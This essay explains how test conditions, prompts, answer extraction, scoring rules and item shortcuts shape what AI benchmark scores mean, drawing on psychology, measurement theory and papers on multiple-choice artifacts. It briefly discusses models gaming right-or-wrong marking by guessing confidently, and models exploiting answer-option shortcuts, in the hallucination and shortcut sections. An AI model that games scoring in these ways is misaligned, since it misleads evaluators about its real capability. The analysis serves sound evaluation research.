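# How Test Conditions Determine What an AI Benchmark Score Means

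## What a benchmark score is and why its meaning is in question

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a procedure for giving them to a model and a rule for scoring its output. The score is usually a percentage. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and companies and governments consult them when deciding whether to buy or deploy one. Most readers want to know something broader than how the model did on those questions, such as whether it can reason about chemistry. They have to infer this from the score, and whether the inference is sound depends partly on the test conditions. Psychologists faced the same problem in testing people long before anyone tested a language model.

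### A child who does not wait

In the marshmallow task, an adult leaves a young child alone with one marshmallow. The child can eat it right away, or get two if it is still there when the adult returns. Psychologists commonly interpret a short wait as weak self-control. They took this interpretation seriously because children who waited longer tended to score higher on the SAT (a US university admissions test) years later and were less likely to abuse drugs.

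Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013), in *Rational snacking*, changed what happened just before the marshmallow task. They randomly assigned 28 children, aged three and a half to nearly six, to two groups of 14. For an art project, the researcher offered each child a jar of worn crayons to use now, or a new set of art supplies if the child waited. After two and a half minutes, she brought children in one group a tray full of supplies, while children in the other got an apology and the old crayons. She then offered one small sticker now or better ones later, and again kept her word only to the first group. The jar and the sticker packet were deliberately hard to open. Every child waited both times, and so saw whether she kept her promises. The same researcher then brought the marshmallow, made her offer and left the room for up to 15 minutes.

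Children who had seen the adult keep her promises waited an average of 12 minutes and 2 seconds, compared with 3 minutes and 2 seconds for the others. Nine of the 14 children in the first group lasted the full 15 minutes, compared with one of 14 in the second. In earlier studies, where children had no such evidence about the adult, the average was about six minutes.

Because the children were randomly assigned, there is no reason to expect more self-control in one group than in the other, so a difference in self-control is a poor explanation of a nine-minute gap. A better explanation is that the children were judging whether to trust the adult. A child who has twice waited for nothing has grounds to doubt the second marshmallow, so eating the first is sensible. *Problem solving is embedded in context… so how do we measure it?* divides the task into three steps. The child has to see the marshmallow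 as a reward, decide that waiting is the way to get more, and then hold out. Only holding out is self-control, but a child who fails at any step eats the marshmallow.

Kidd and colleagues also considered whether the broken promises had simply put children in a bad mood. They compared contentedness, smiling and fidgeting in the first 30 seconds of the wait and found no systematic difference, although with 14 children per group they could easily have missed a modest one. They did not conclude that self-control is irrelevant, and five children in the reliable group also ate early.

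With only 28 children in the sample, the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A later experiment, *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, found smaller gaps in the same direction. Children waited 734 seconds at baseline, and 535 and 394 seconds in two groups that had experienced failed commitments. Walter Mischel, the psychologist most closely associated with the task, told Science News in *Delaying gratification is about worldview as much as willpower* that the finding made good sense but didn't surprise him, since he had reported related results in 1961. Kidd replied that nobody had previously changed young children's beliefs about an adult's trustworthiness and seen their waiting times on the task change as a result. That seems right, and it matters because a correlation between home life and waiting is consistent with both explanations,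 whereas the experiment changed one possible cause without changing the other.

Three terms help apply this case to AI. The *measured behaviour* is the response that a test records, here the time until the child's first lick or bite. The *construct* is the property that testers want to measure but cannot observe directly, here self-control. *Equivocation* occurs when a response has several possible explanations and the test does not distinguish between them. In the ordinary marshmallow task, "did not wait" is equivocal. Researchers needed a second condition, with a different history of promises, to distinguish between the explanations.

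### From one question to a percentage

GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmarks, describes GPQA as clearly saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the strongest models from one another. Its simple format still makes it a good example for following a single item, such as a chemistry question whose correct answer is B.

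People made choices about this item before testing any model on it. Someone wrote the question, decided how hard it should be, and gave it four answer options instead of a blank space. Someone else then chose GPQA-Diamond as a proxy for what they wanted to measure, perhaps scientific reasoning or usefulness in a laboratory.

Next, an evaluator wraps the question in a *prompt*, the text that the model receives. The prompt might ask for only a letter, or for reasoning followed by a letter, and it might include worked examples. These choices are not part of the chemistry question, and two teams can report a score on "GPQA-Diamond" with different prompts. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* uses this benchmark to show how teams run different implementations under one name.

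Choosing a model to test involves several decisions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to document which company serves the model, because different providers may run the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. For example, one provider may allow shorter inputs, and another may store the model's numbers at lower precision to save money. The evaluator also sets the reasoning effort, which governs how much intermediate reasoning the model produces before it answers, and decides whether to leave the safeguards on. Epoch AI names bugs and instabilities at the provider as the biggest source of evaluation errors, with newer models the most affected.

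The model then assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get the answer B on one run and C on the next. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely piece. Even at temperature zero, some variation remains, for example because of how a provider batches requests. The evaluator therefore has to decide how many times to ask each question.

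The model may respond with a page of text, and a short program has to find the answer in it. Suppose the program searches for the word "Answer" followed by a letter, but the model ends with "so the second option is correct". The model has answered the chemistry question correctly, but the program doesn't find the answer. Bean, Hafner and colleagues describe a common version of this problem in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*. Many benchmarks require answers in JSON, a structured data format, so a model that is bad at producing JSON can appear incapable of a wide range of other tasks.

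Then comes the scoring rule. With a single letter the rule can be a comparison with the answer key. For open-ended questions evaluators often have a second language model grade the output against written criteria, which brings in that model's errors as well. And if the evaluator asked more than once, the attempts have to become one mark. Say that four attempts at the chemistry question gave B, C, C and C:

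| Rule for combining the four attempts | Mark for the item |
|---|---|
| Average over attempts | 0.25 |
| Majority answer | 0 |
| At least one attempt correct | 1 |

The outputs are the same in every row. An evaluator who wants to know how often a user would get the right answer should use the average. One who wants to know whether the model can produce the right answer at all might prefer the last rule, though guessing at random among four options would also produce at least one B in four attempts about 68% of the time.

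Finally, the evaluator averages the results over all the items and reports a percentage. Even this step involves a decision about what to measure. The average describes accuracy on these particular questions, while estimating accuracy on questions of this kind in general requires a statistical model. NIST, the US standards institute, has tested such a model on 22 language models and three benchmarks. An evaluator worried about rare, dangerous failures may not want an average at all.

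On GPQA, these choices often change the score very little. When Epoch AI compared developers' self-reported scores with its own standardised runs, for models released between 2023 and 2025, most matched closely. This is evidence against the suspicion that developers routinely inflate their scores, but it is weaker evidence about what the scores mean. If the public questions were in a model's training data, every team that uses them will get the same high score and can draw the same wrong conclusion from it.

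Practice is even less settled for other benchmarks. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations were only beginning to emerge.

### Performance and capability

The *elicitation conditions* are everything around the test item that affects the response: the system's prior training, the instructions, the number of attempts, the tools, the budget and the setting. Answer extraction and scoring come after the response, so they affect only what the test records of it. *Performance* is what a system did on a particular test under particular conditions, while *capability* is what it can do across a stated range of conditions.

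A claim based on a benchmark score can be about a performance, a capability or a construct. "The model got 80% on these questions, with this prompt, one attempt each and no tools" describes a performance. "The model can answer graduate-level chemistry questions, however the user phrases them" describes a capability, and one run with one prompt is weak evidence for it. "The model reasons about chemistry" describes a construct, something that would explain the capability.

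Evaluators disagree about what a fair test of capability requires. Giving every model the same prompt keeps the comparison consistent. But a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out, a poor result with an unsuitable prompt gives little information about what the model could do with a better one. Tuning the prompt to each model avoids this problem, but the comparison may then be unfair because the evaluator worked harder on one model's prompt than on another's. The better choice depends on the purpose of the test. A buyer who will use one fixed prompt has good reason to test with it, while someone trying to rule out a dangerous capability has good reason to look for the prompt that draws out the model's strongest performance.

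### Validity belongs to the interpretation

According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, theorists in the first half of the twentieth century treated validity as a fixed property of a test, which they could express as a statistic showing how well its scores correlated with some other measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) disagreed in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, writing that one does not validate a test, "but only a principle for making inferences."

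They give the example of an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when the students hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety takes more evidence, because it might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat too. If the scores also correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims, the ambition explanation becomes less plausible. The evidence then better supports interpreting the scores as a measure of anxiety, even though the test itself has not changed.

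On this view, *validity* is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation of a test score, so a test can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. Cronbach and Meehl mention a mathematics test on which students often misread the questions. A low mark on such a test does not show that a student is weak at mathematics, but it may still predict quite well how the student will do on the next test with similar wording.

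Forty years later, Messick stated the view most broadly in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. He wrote that scores depend on the items, the people responding and the context of the assessment, so evidence is always needed to show whether an interpretation holds for other people and settings. One of his examples applies almost unchanged to AI. A test of subject knowledge that demands a lot of reading will underestimate what poor readers know, but if the aim is to predict success in a job that needs both the knowledge and the reading, the reading demand belongs in the test. Similarly, a model may score low because it answers chemistry questions correctly but in the wrong data format. That score understates the model's knowledge of chemistry, but it is informative for a company whose software accepts only that format.

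Whether a benchmark is valid depends on what someone wants to conclude from its score. Benchmark authors often leave this open. Bean and colleagues reviewed more than four hundred benchmarks and found that about half of the papers did not clearly define what the benchmark was meant to measure.

Evaluating a claim based on a benchmark score requires finding out which other explanations the test left open. A model that correctly answers B to a chemistry question may have reasoned about the chemistry, guessed, or remembered the question, and an incorrect C has at least as many possible explanations. Probability theory can express how strongly a response supports one explanation over another, which depends on the conditions under which the model responded. The most important conditions are the test items, the model's prior training, the instructions, repetition, and the tools and scoring rule.

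## How test conditions enter the inference from a response to a capability

### The same result from different procedures

Two laboratories can publish the same finding under the same name after treating their animals quite differently. *The multiplicity of experimental protocols* (Sullivan, 2009) examines this problem in the neuroscience of memory. It divides a standard method for producing an effect into three parts. *Production procedures* specify which stimuli the animal gets, in what arrangement, and how many times. *Measurement procedures* specify which response the experimenter records, and how. *Detection procedures* specify what the measurements must show before the experimenter can say that the animal has learned.

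Her main example in mice is social recognition memory, the ability to recognise an individual after an earlier meeting. In a study from 2000, Kogan and colleagues put a juvenile mouse into an adult's cage for two minutes and returned it 24 hours later for another two. An observer with a stopwatch timed how long the adult spent sniffing, grooming or closely following the juvenile. Unlike seven normal adults, seven adults with a genetic mutation investigated the juvenile as much at the second meeting as at the first. The researchers concluded that the mutants had not formed a long-term memory of it. Richter and colleagues also waited 24 hours in their 2005 study, but their meetings lasted four minutes, and at the second meeting the adult met two juveniles together, the familiar one and a new one. Their adult mice were younger and of a different strain.

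Both teams gave some mice a drug that blocks protein synthesis, and they got similar data. Sullivan argues that this similarity doesn't establish that they measured the same process, because a longer meeting or a different test might set off different events in the brain that happen to produce similar behaviour. She has some evidence that this could happen, since researchers who stimulated cells in the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory, found that the strength and frequency of the stimulation affected which chemical pathway became active. That finding is far from showing that the two groups of mice used different processes, and Sullivan leaves the question open.

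She also noticed that when Richter's team got different results from a third laboratory, they attributed this to differences in procedure, but they did not mention how their procedure differed from Kogan's. Sullivan suspects this was because their results agreed with Kogan's. Most people would probably do the same, but two procedures can produce the same results by accident or for a bad reason, so agreement needs an explanation too.

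Sullivan's three parts fit a benchmark fairly well. The elicitation conditions are its production procedures, and answer extraction and marking are its measurement procedures. A detection procedure would be a rule such as "a system has this capability if it solves at least 90% of problems with up to five steps". A benchmark that reports only a percentage has no such rule, so readers have to supply their own. As with the mice, two models with the same score may have reached it in different ways.

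Standardising every procedure would not solve this. Sullivan points out that tight control helps an experimenter decide between explanations of what happened in the laboratory, but also makes the laboratory less like the world outside. A four-option question with a fixed prompt is easy to control, but few chemists encounter questions in that form in their work.

Taken too far, though, her argument would make it impossible to learn anything general. If every difference in procedure might matter, an evaluator could infer nothing about one prompt from a result with another. Evaluators need some way to decide which differences are important.

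### Capability as a disposition

In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) propose that evaluators treat a capability as a *disposition*, a stable property concerning what a thing would do under certain conditions. Fragility is the usual example. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile because it would probably break if something hit it hard enough, even if nothing ever does. Similarly, a system can have a capability for arithmetic when nobody is asking it to add.

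They describe a disposition with the expression

p(v | π, θ)

which is the probability of the behaviour v, given the context π and the properties θ of the system. To measure the disposition, an evaluator holds the system fixed, varies the context and records how the probability changes. For multi-step arithmetic, v might be a correct final answer, and π might include the number of steps, the number of digits and the amount of carrying. The evaluator has to choose and measure these features before looking at the system's results. What comes out is a curve, or a surface if there are several features, and one can read from it, for example, the largest number of steps at which the system still nearly always succeeds.

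An average can hide the shape of that curve. For example, a benchmark might have 50 short sums and 50 long ones. System A gets every short sum right and every long one wrong, while system B gets half of each kind right, so both score 50%. If the benchmark's author had written 80 short sums and 20 long ones, the same two systems would have scored 80% and 50%.

Voudouris and colleagues make a similar point about a cup of tea. Suppose that nobody has a theory of heat, and someone wants to know how hot the tea is. They collect eight indicators, including several glass tubes of unknown liquids with one mark on each, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. They dip each one in the tea and note whether the liquid passes the mark, the chocolate melts or the person flinches. Five of the eight respond, so they record the tea's temperature as "62.5%". The number has some value, because hotter tea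 would set off more of the indicators. But it depends on which indicators happened to be available, and it gives no way to predict how a ninth would respond. Voudouris and colleagues think that a score of 62.5% on a mathematics benchmark has the same weakness.

Some evaluators use *item response theory*, a family of statistical models from educational testing, to get more out of the same data. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each system j an ability θⱼ and each item i a difficulty bᵢ. (This θ is a single number for ability, whereas the θ above covers all the relevant properties of a system.) The probability of a correct answer is

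p(correct) = exp(θⱼ − bᵢ) / (1 + exp(θⱼ − bᵢ)).

A system whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is one unit higher succeeds about 73% of the time. The evaluator estimates the abilities and difficulties together from a table of which systems got which items right.

Voudouris and colleagues object to using this model without a theory of what makes the items hard. Without one, a high difficulty means only that many systems failed the item, and a high ability means only that the system tended to pass. Two items can have the same difficulty for unrelated reasons, and the model doesn't show how to write a third, equally hard item. The estimates also depend on which systems are in the table. It seems that a property of one system shouldn't depend on the others, just as the fragility of a glass doesn't depend on the other glasses in the cupboard.

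There is a good reply, and they supply part of it themselves. Item response theory allows for a theory of difficulty. Psychologists who study working memory can predict from theory which versions of a recall task will be harder, and one extension of the Rasch model, the linear logistic test model, lets evaluators go beyond the items they tested. The rest of the reply comes from the algebra of the Rasch model, in which the log-odds of getting an item right are θ_A − bᵢ for system A and θ_B − bᵢ for system B. When one is subtracted from the other, the difficulty bᵢ cancels, leaving θ_A − θ_B. So if the model is correct, adding other systems to the table may move the zero point of the scale, but it should not change the distance between A and B, apart from estimation error. An evaluator can check this by refitting the model with different systems.

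This answers the complaint about the comparison group, but only where the model fits. If A's developer trained it heavily on one type of item, the gap between A and B will vary by item type, so no single number describes it. The reply also does not answer the main complaint, because a stable ranking does not explain why the systems fail. Still, a list of items by estimated difficulty seems a reasonable starting point for a theory. Voudouris and colleagues note that early work on thermometers made progress even though it relied on a mistaken theory of heat.

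Their own proposal is also at an early stage. They illustrate it with arithmetic but report no measurements, and they accept that nobody yet knows which features make most tasks hard for language models. That limits how much an evaluator can do with the account today. The account does give a clear standard that a claim about capability should include the range of contexts it covers.

### How much one answer is worth

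A small invented example shows how much the conditions affect what a single response is worth as evidence. Suppose that a system either can or cannot solve a certain kind of problem, and that an evaluator begins by thinking the two equally likely. The evaluator gives it one problem. A capable system would answer correctly with probability 0.9, allowing for the occasional slip, and an incapable one with probability 0.1. If the answer is correct, Bayes' rule gives

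P(capable | correct) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90.

Now suppose that the conditions offer an easier way to the right answer. Perhaps the correct option is usually the longest one, or the system has seen the answer in training. An incapable system now succeeds with probability 0.8, and the same correct answer gives

P(capable | correct) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53.

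The evaluator has learned almost nothing. The response is the same in both cases, and so is the chance that a capable system would give it. The cases differ only in how often an incapable system would give the same response, and a benchmark score does not include that rate.

Failures can lose their value in a similar way. Suppose that the problem takes a page of working, and the evaluator cuts off the output after a few lines. A capable system now finishes with the right answer only 20% of the time, and an incapable one 5% of the time. After a failure,

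P(capable | wrong) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.46.

Under the original conditions, a failure would have lowered the probability to 0.10. With the tight limit, a failure hardly moves the probability from 0.5, because nearly every system fails.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had a measure for this. He used the word *equivocation* for the average uncertainty that remains about what someone sent after the receiver has seen what arrived. Here the capability plays the part of the message, and the response is what arrives. With C for whether the system is capable and R for its response, the equivocation is

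H(C | R) = −Σ p(r) Σ p(c | r) log₂ p(c | r)

where the first sum runs over the two possible responses and the second over capable and incapable. Before the test, the uncertainty is exactly 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. A perfect test would reduce it to 0.

| Conditions | Correct if capable | Correct if incapable | P(capable) after a correct answer | P(capable) after a wrong answer | Equivocation |
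|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.47 bits |
| Easy way to the answer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.99 bits |
| Tight output limit | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.96 bits |

By this measure the last two tests are about equally poor, but in different ways. When there is an easy way to the answer, a success is weak evidence of the capability, though a failure is still some evidence against it. The tight output limit makes a failure weak evidence that the capability is missing. A system that succeeds under that limit probably has the capability, but successes are so rare that the equivocation stays high. An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous capability relies on failures, and so should worry most about conditions that make capable systems fail.

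Asking more questions can help. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that the system is capable by the ratio of a capable system's chance of success to an incapable system's. That ratio is 9 under ordinary conditions and 1.125 when there is a shortcut to the answer, so it would take 19 correct answers in a row with the shortcut to provide as much evidence as one without it. This assumes that the questions are independent. If the same flaw runs through the whole benchmark, a system that exploits it once will exploit it every time, and later correct answers will add much less evidence than the calculation suggests.

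Evaluators rarely know these probabilities, and real capabilities come in degrees. The example is still useful because it shows that evaluators need to estimate how often a system without the capability would give the same response under the same conditions.

### Comparing people and models

The calculation above concerned one system. Comparing two systems, or a system and a person, also requires the test to work the same way for both. Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, state this condition formally, using a definition by Meredith. Let X be the score, ξ the construct and g the group that the test-taker belongs to. A test has *measurement invariance* if

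F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every score, every group and every level y of the construct, where F is the cumulative distribution of scores. Someone who already knows how capable a test-taker is could not predict the score any better by also learning the group. The same condition can apply to settings, with g standing for one prompt format or another.

A simple model of a single item shows two ways in which invariance can fail:

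Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ.

Here αᵢ is a baseline, λᵢ is how strongly the item's score depends on the construct, and εᵢ is noise. If αᵢ is lower for one group, its members get lower scores than equally capable members of another group. A required data format could lower αᵢ for models that are bad at producing it. If λᵢ is close to zero for one group, the item measures very little in that group, even if it works well in others.

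A language model may appear to have a human personality on a questionnaire just by giving the same answer to every question. On one standard questionnaire, people average between 2.89 and 3.66 on each of five traits, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sühr and colleagues point out that a model would score exactly 3 by always giving the same answer. The questionnaire balances statements like "I am outgoing" with statements like "I am quiet", and reverses the scoring of the second kind. A model that strongly agrees with both gets a 5 and a 1, which average to 3. Some models seem to do this, including some of the larger ones that developers have trained to follow instructions.

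Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop interpreting scores on human tests as evidence that AI systems have human traits. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may well display a number even though the arm has no heart. Psychologists built these tests from theories about people and checked them on samples of people, so a model's score doesn't automatically mean the same thing as a person's. Someone who passes a law exam can usually do many other things that the exam doesn't test, but a model with the same mark may not be able to.

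Giving models human tests may still be useful. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparisons with people can offer insight into what models can do. And if validity belongs to an interpretation, as Cronbach and Meehl argued, some interpretations don't need people and models to be alike. For example, a law firm could use an exam to choose between models if it found that models with higher marks also draft better contracts, even if the exam measures something different in law students. The firm would need evidence from models, though, and couldn't rely on evidence from students.

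Another defence is to use benchmarks only to rank models rather than to measure traits. When researchers recreated the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, the models' accuracies changed but their ranking stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues agree that this is valuable, but add that rankings are stable only when all the models had the same training data, which is not the case for commercial language models. Their example is MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark with 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions. A ten-point improvement adds about 30 correct answers in chemistry but about 176 in law. A developer can therefore move a model up the ranking by training it on legal texts, without making it more intelligent in any general sense.

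A benchmark designed for AI can also fail the invariance condition. Checking is difficult because the usual statistical methods need a sample from a population of test-takers, and nobody has settled what the population of language models is. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but developers had built many of them from the same few originals. Sühr and colleagues' argument seems strongest as a demand to test for invariance before comparing scores, whether the test was first designed for humans or for AI. Their title makes a stronger claim, but in the paper they allow that human tests could be recalibrated for models.

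### Accuracy and willingness to answer

Test-takers with the same capability can also differ in how readily they answer. *Signal detection theory* separates capability from this readiness. In a typical experiment, a listener hears noise, sometimes with a faint tone in it, and says after each trial whether there was a tone. The hit rate is how often the listener says yes when there was a tone, and the false-alarm rate is how often they say yes when there wasn't.

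Two listeners both have a hit rate of 0.84. The first has a false-alarm rate of 0.16 and the second has one of 0.50. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Since z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.16) about −1 and z(0.50) exactly 0, d′ is about 2 for the first listener and about 1 for the second. The second listener hears the tone less well, and makes up for it by saying yes more often. Someone who looked only at the hit rates would think that the two were equally good. (The formula assumes that the listener's impressions follow two normal curves with the same spread, which is often only roughly true.)

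A benchmark that reports only accuracy has a similar problem. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, counts wrong answers and unanswered questions separately. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives these results for two of the company's models:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, scores two points higher on accuracy but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported a similar difference between earlier models, with o1-preview and o1-mini leaving questions unanswered more often than gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini.

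It is harder to say which of the two models in the table could produce more right answers. For each question that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined, an evaluator would need to know whether its best guess would have been right. One can treat a right guess as the tone and offering an answer as saying yes. If its best guesses would have been right on 24% of all the questions, the same as o4-mini's accuracy, then per 100 questions it offered 22 of its 24 right guesses and 26 of its 76 wrong ones, for a d′ of about 1.8. It would have no more right answers available than o4-mini, but it would be good at telling which of its guesses were right. If its best guesses would have been right on 35% of the questions, d′ falls to about 0.6. It would then have more right answers available than o4-mini, but would have withheld 13 of the 35. The published percentages are consistent with both cases. Requiring an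 answer to every question would help to decide between them.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's post, shows why ordinary marking favours guessing. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. A test-taker who wants the highest score should therefore always guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, including GPQA, mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On a hundred four-option questions, a model that can work out 60 answers and guesses the rest would average 70%, while an equally capable model that leaves the rest blank would get 60%.

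They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Answering is then worth more than "I don't know" when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which is true exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula) and 9 points at 0.9. With a one-point penalty, the SimpleQA results above would become −4 points per hundred questions for gpt-5-thinking-mini and −51 for o4-mini. That comparison is a little unfair, because nobody had told either model about a penalty. This is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold in the instructions, where a model can respond to it.

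They also argue that right-or-wrong marking is one reason models still state falsehoods confidently, since developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks. This is plausible, but they support it with an argument about incentives, not an experiment. The incentive also can't be the only influence, because gpt-5-thinking-mini left half of the questions unanswered even though accuracy gave it no credit for this. Even if they are wrong about the cause, accuracy still mixes what a model can answer with how willing it is to guess.

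### Whether a capability is just a score

All of this assumes that a capability is something beyond the score. An *operationalist* would deny this and say that a capability is just the score a system gets under stated operations, so it is confused to ask whether the score reflects the "real" capability.

The idea comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who wrote in 1927 that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he had a practical reason to think about measurement, because his laboratory reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had before. Every existing pressure gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to establish new measures. His main example was length. People measure a table with a ruler, but they find the distance to the moon by timing light's round trip.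 Bridgman held that these are strictly two concepts, and that scientists may call both length only for practical reasons, because the two methods give the same numbers where both can be used.

This approach is useful for AI because it forces evaluators to state their prompt, tools and scoring rule, and discourages them from announcing that a model can "reason" because it did well on a test with that word in the title. It also fits how benchmarks change. When models get nearly everything right on one benchmark, evaluators move to a harder one, much as Bridgman moved to a new gauge, and often keep using the same word for what it measures. His condition for keeping the word, that the two benchmarks agree about the models both can tell apart, is a sensible minimum.

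Operationalism is problematic as a complete account of capability, because if a test's operations define the concept it measures, every test is automatically valid. In the marshmallow experiment, self-control would simply be the time a child waits, so two broken promises would have reduced the child's self-control. An operationalist can accept that conclusion, but then can't distinguish self-control from trust.

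The philosopher Carl Hempel raised a different problem. If each set of operations has its own concept, science ends up with endless kinds of length and temperature, with no simple account connecting them. On that view, chemistry questions with a prompt that allows only a letter as the answer would test one capability, and the same questions with a prompt that allows reasoning would test another. A buyer who planned to use a third prompt could conclude nothing from either score.

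Bridgman later admitted that equating meaning with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". Psychologists, who had adopted his idea more enthusiastically than most physicists, moved to a looser version by the 1950s. They treated an operational definition as a provisional way to measure something, and used several different operations where they could. That version is compatible with treating a capability as a disposition. The score under stated conditions is evidence about part of the curve, and the claim about capability concerns the rest.

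Bridgman's caution still applies to the untested parts of the curve. Voudouris and colleagues hope to estimate dangerous capabilities, such as designing a harmful chemical synthesis, by varying the difficulty of harmless tasks with a similar structure and extrapolating. Engineers similarly estimate a material's strength without breaking it, but they have broken enough similar material to know how far the trend continues. An evaluator who may never run the dangerous task has no results on it to compare with those from the harmless tasks, and so has to rely on a theory that both are difficult for the same reasons.

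## The test items: what else can produce or prevent a correct answer

In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans became famous for answering arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a write-up of Melanie Mitchell's keynote at a 2025 machine-learning conference, describes how he fooled scientists. Hans could perform even when his trainer was absent, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. In 1907, the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans could answer only if he could see the questioner's face and the questioner knew the answer. Hans was reading small changes of expression that told him when to stop tapping.

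A *shortcut* is a feature of a test that allows success without the capability the test is meant to measure, as the questioner's face did here. An *auxiliary demand* is something a task requires in addition to that capability, so a capable subject can fail. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) gives the example of the mirror test, in which researchers mark an animal and watch whether it uses a mirror to find and remove the mark. An animal that recognises itself may still fail because it doesn't care about the mark. In terms of the probabilities in the previous section, a shortcut raises an incapable system's chance of success, and an auxiliary demand lowers a capable system's.

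### Answering without the question

One way to look for shortcuts in a multiple-choice test is to delete the questions. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models of the time only the answer options from three benchmarks, along with a few worked examples of the format. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher than always choosing the most common answer would have. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, on HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark. People had written HellaSwag's correct options and a language model had written the wrong ones, so the models may have been able to pick out the correct options by their style.

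To find the cause, the researchers first tested for memorised items. They showed the models each question with four identical or blank options, so that only a model that had already seen the item could know which letter was right. The models beat the baseline only once, and barely. Next, the researchers asked about each option separately. On two of the benchmarks, the models were less accurate this way than when they saw the options together, which suggests that they were comparing them. Sometimes a model could also reconstruct the question from the options. In 42% of the 43 cases where one model guessed an answerable question and then answered it correctly, the guessed question meant the same as the original. Reconstructing a question takes some reasoning, though not the kind the item was written to test.

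Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the correct answer from the options alone, then tested it on items it had not trained on.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Trained on options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
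| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% |

Several of these benchmarks are repaired versions of older ones. TruthfulQA went from four options to two after other researchers showed that picking the odd one out often worked. GoldenSwag is a selection of HellaSwag items chosen partly to reduce this problem, and untrained models do score lower on it when they aren't given the question. But the trained model scored higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, where it got 87%. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, which should make guessing harder, but a language model wrote the additional wrong options. MMMU-Pro's questions are about images, and the trained model was given neither the image nor the question.

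These rates affect how strongly a correct answer indicates capability. In the earlier invented example, a correct answer multiplied the odds of capability by 9. If an incapable system could answer 41% of the questions correctly, as the trained model did on MMLU-Pro, the multiplier would fall to about 2.2.

Models may not take this shortcut in an ordinary test. The same small model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro's options before this training, so much of its 41% came from practising the shortcut. A model that can see the question may also not need it. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a set of 820 commonsense questions to expose models that rely too heavily on the options. They tested 12 models and found no sign of such reliance when the models could see the question. They concluded that exploiting the options does not by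 itself explain why models rank highly on multiple-choice leaderboards. That is good evidence about those models, but a developer who trains a later model on many multiple-choice items might well teach it the shortcut unintentionally.

Removing the options avoids the problem. Chandak and colleagues gave a model difficult mathematics problems with and without options, and compared its multiple-choice marks with a reliable check of its free answers. Agreement between the two was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 85% of the disagreements, the model got the multiple-choice version right but could not solve the problem without options. It may have earned some of that credit by checking each option, as a person who can't solve an equation can still try each option in it. But users rarely give a language model a set of possible answers to check.

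### Taking away the right answer

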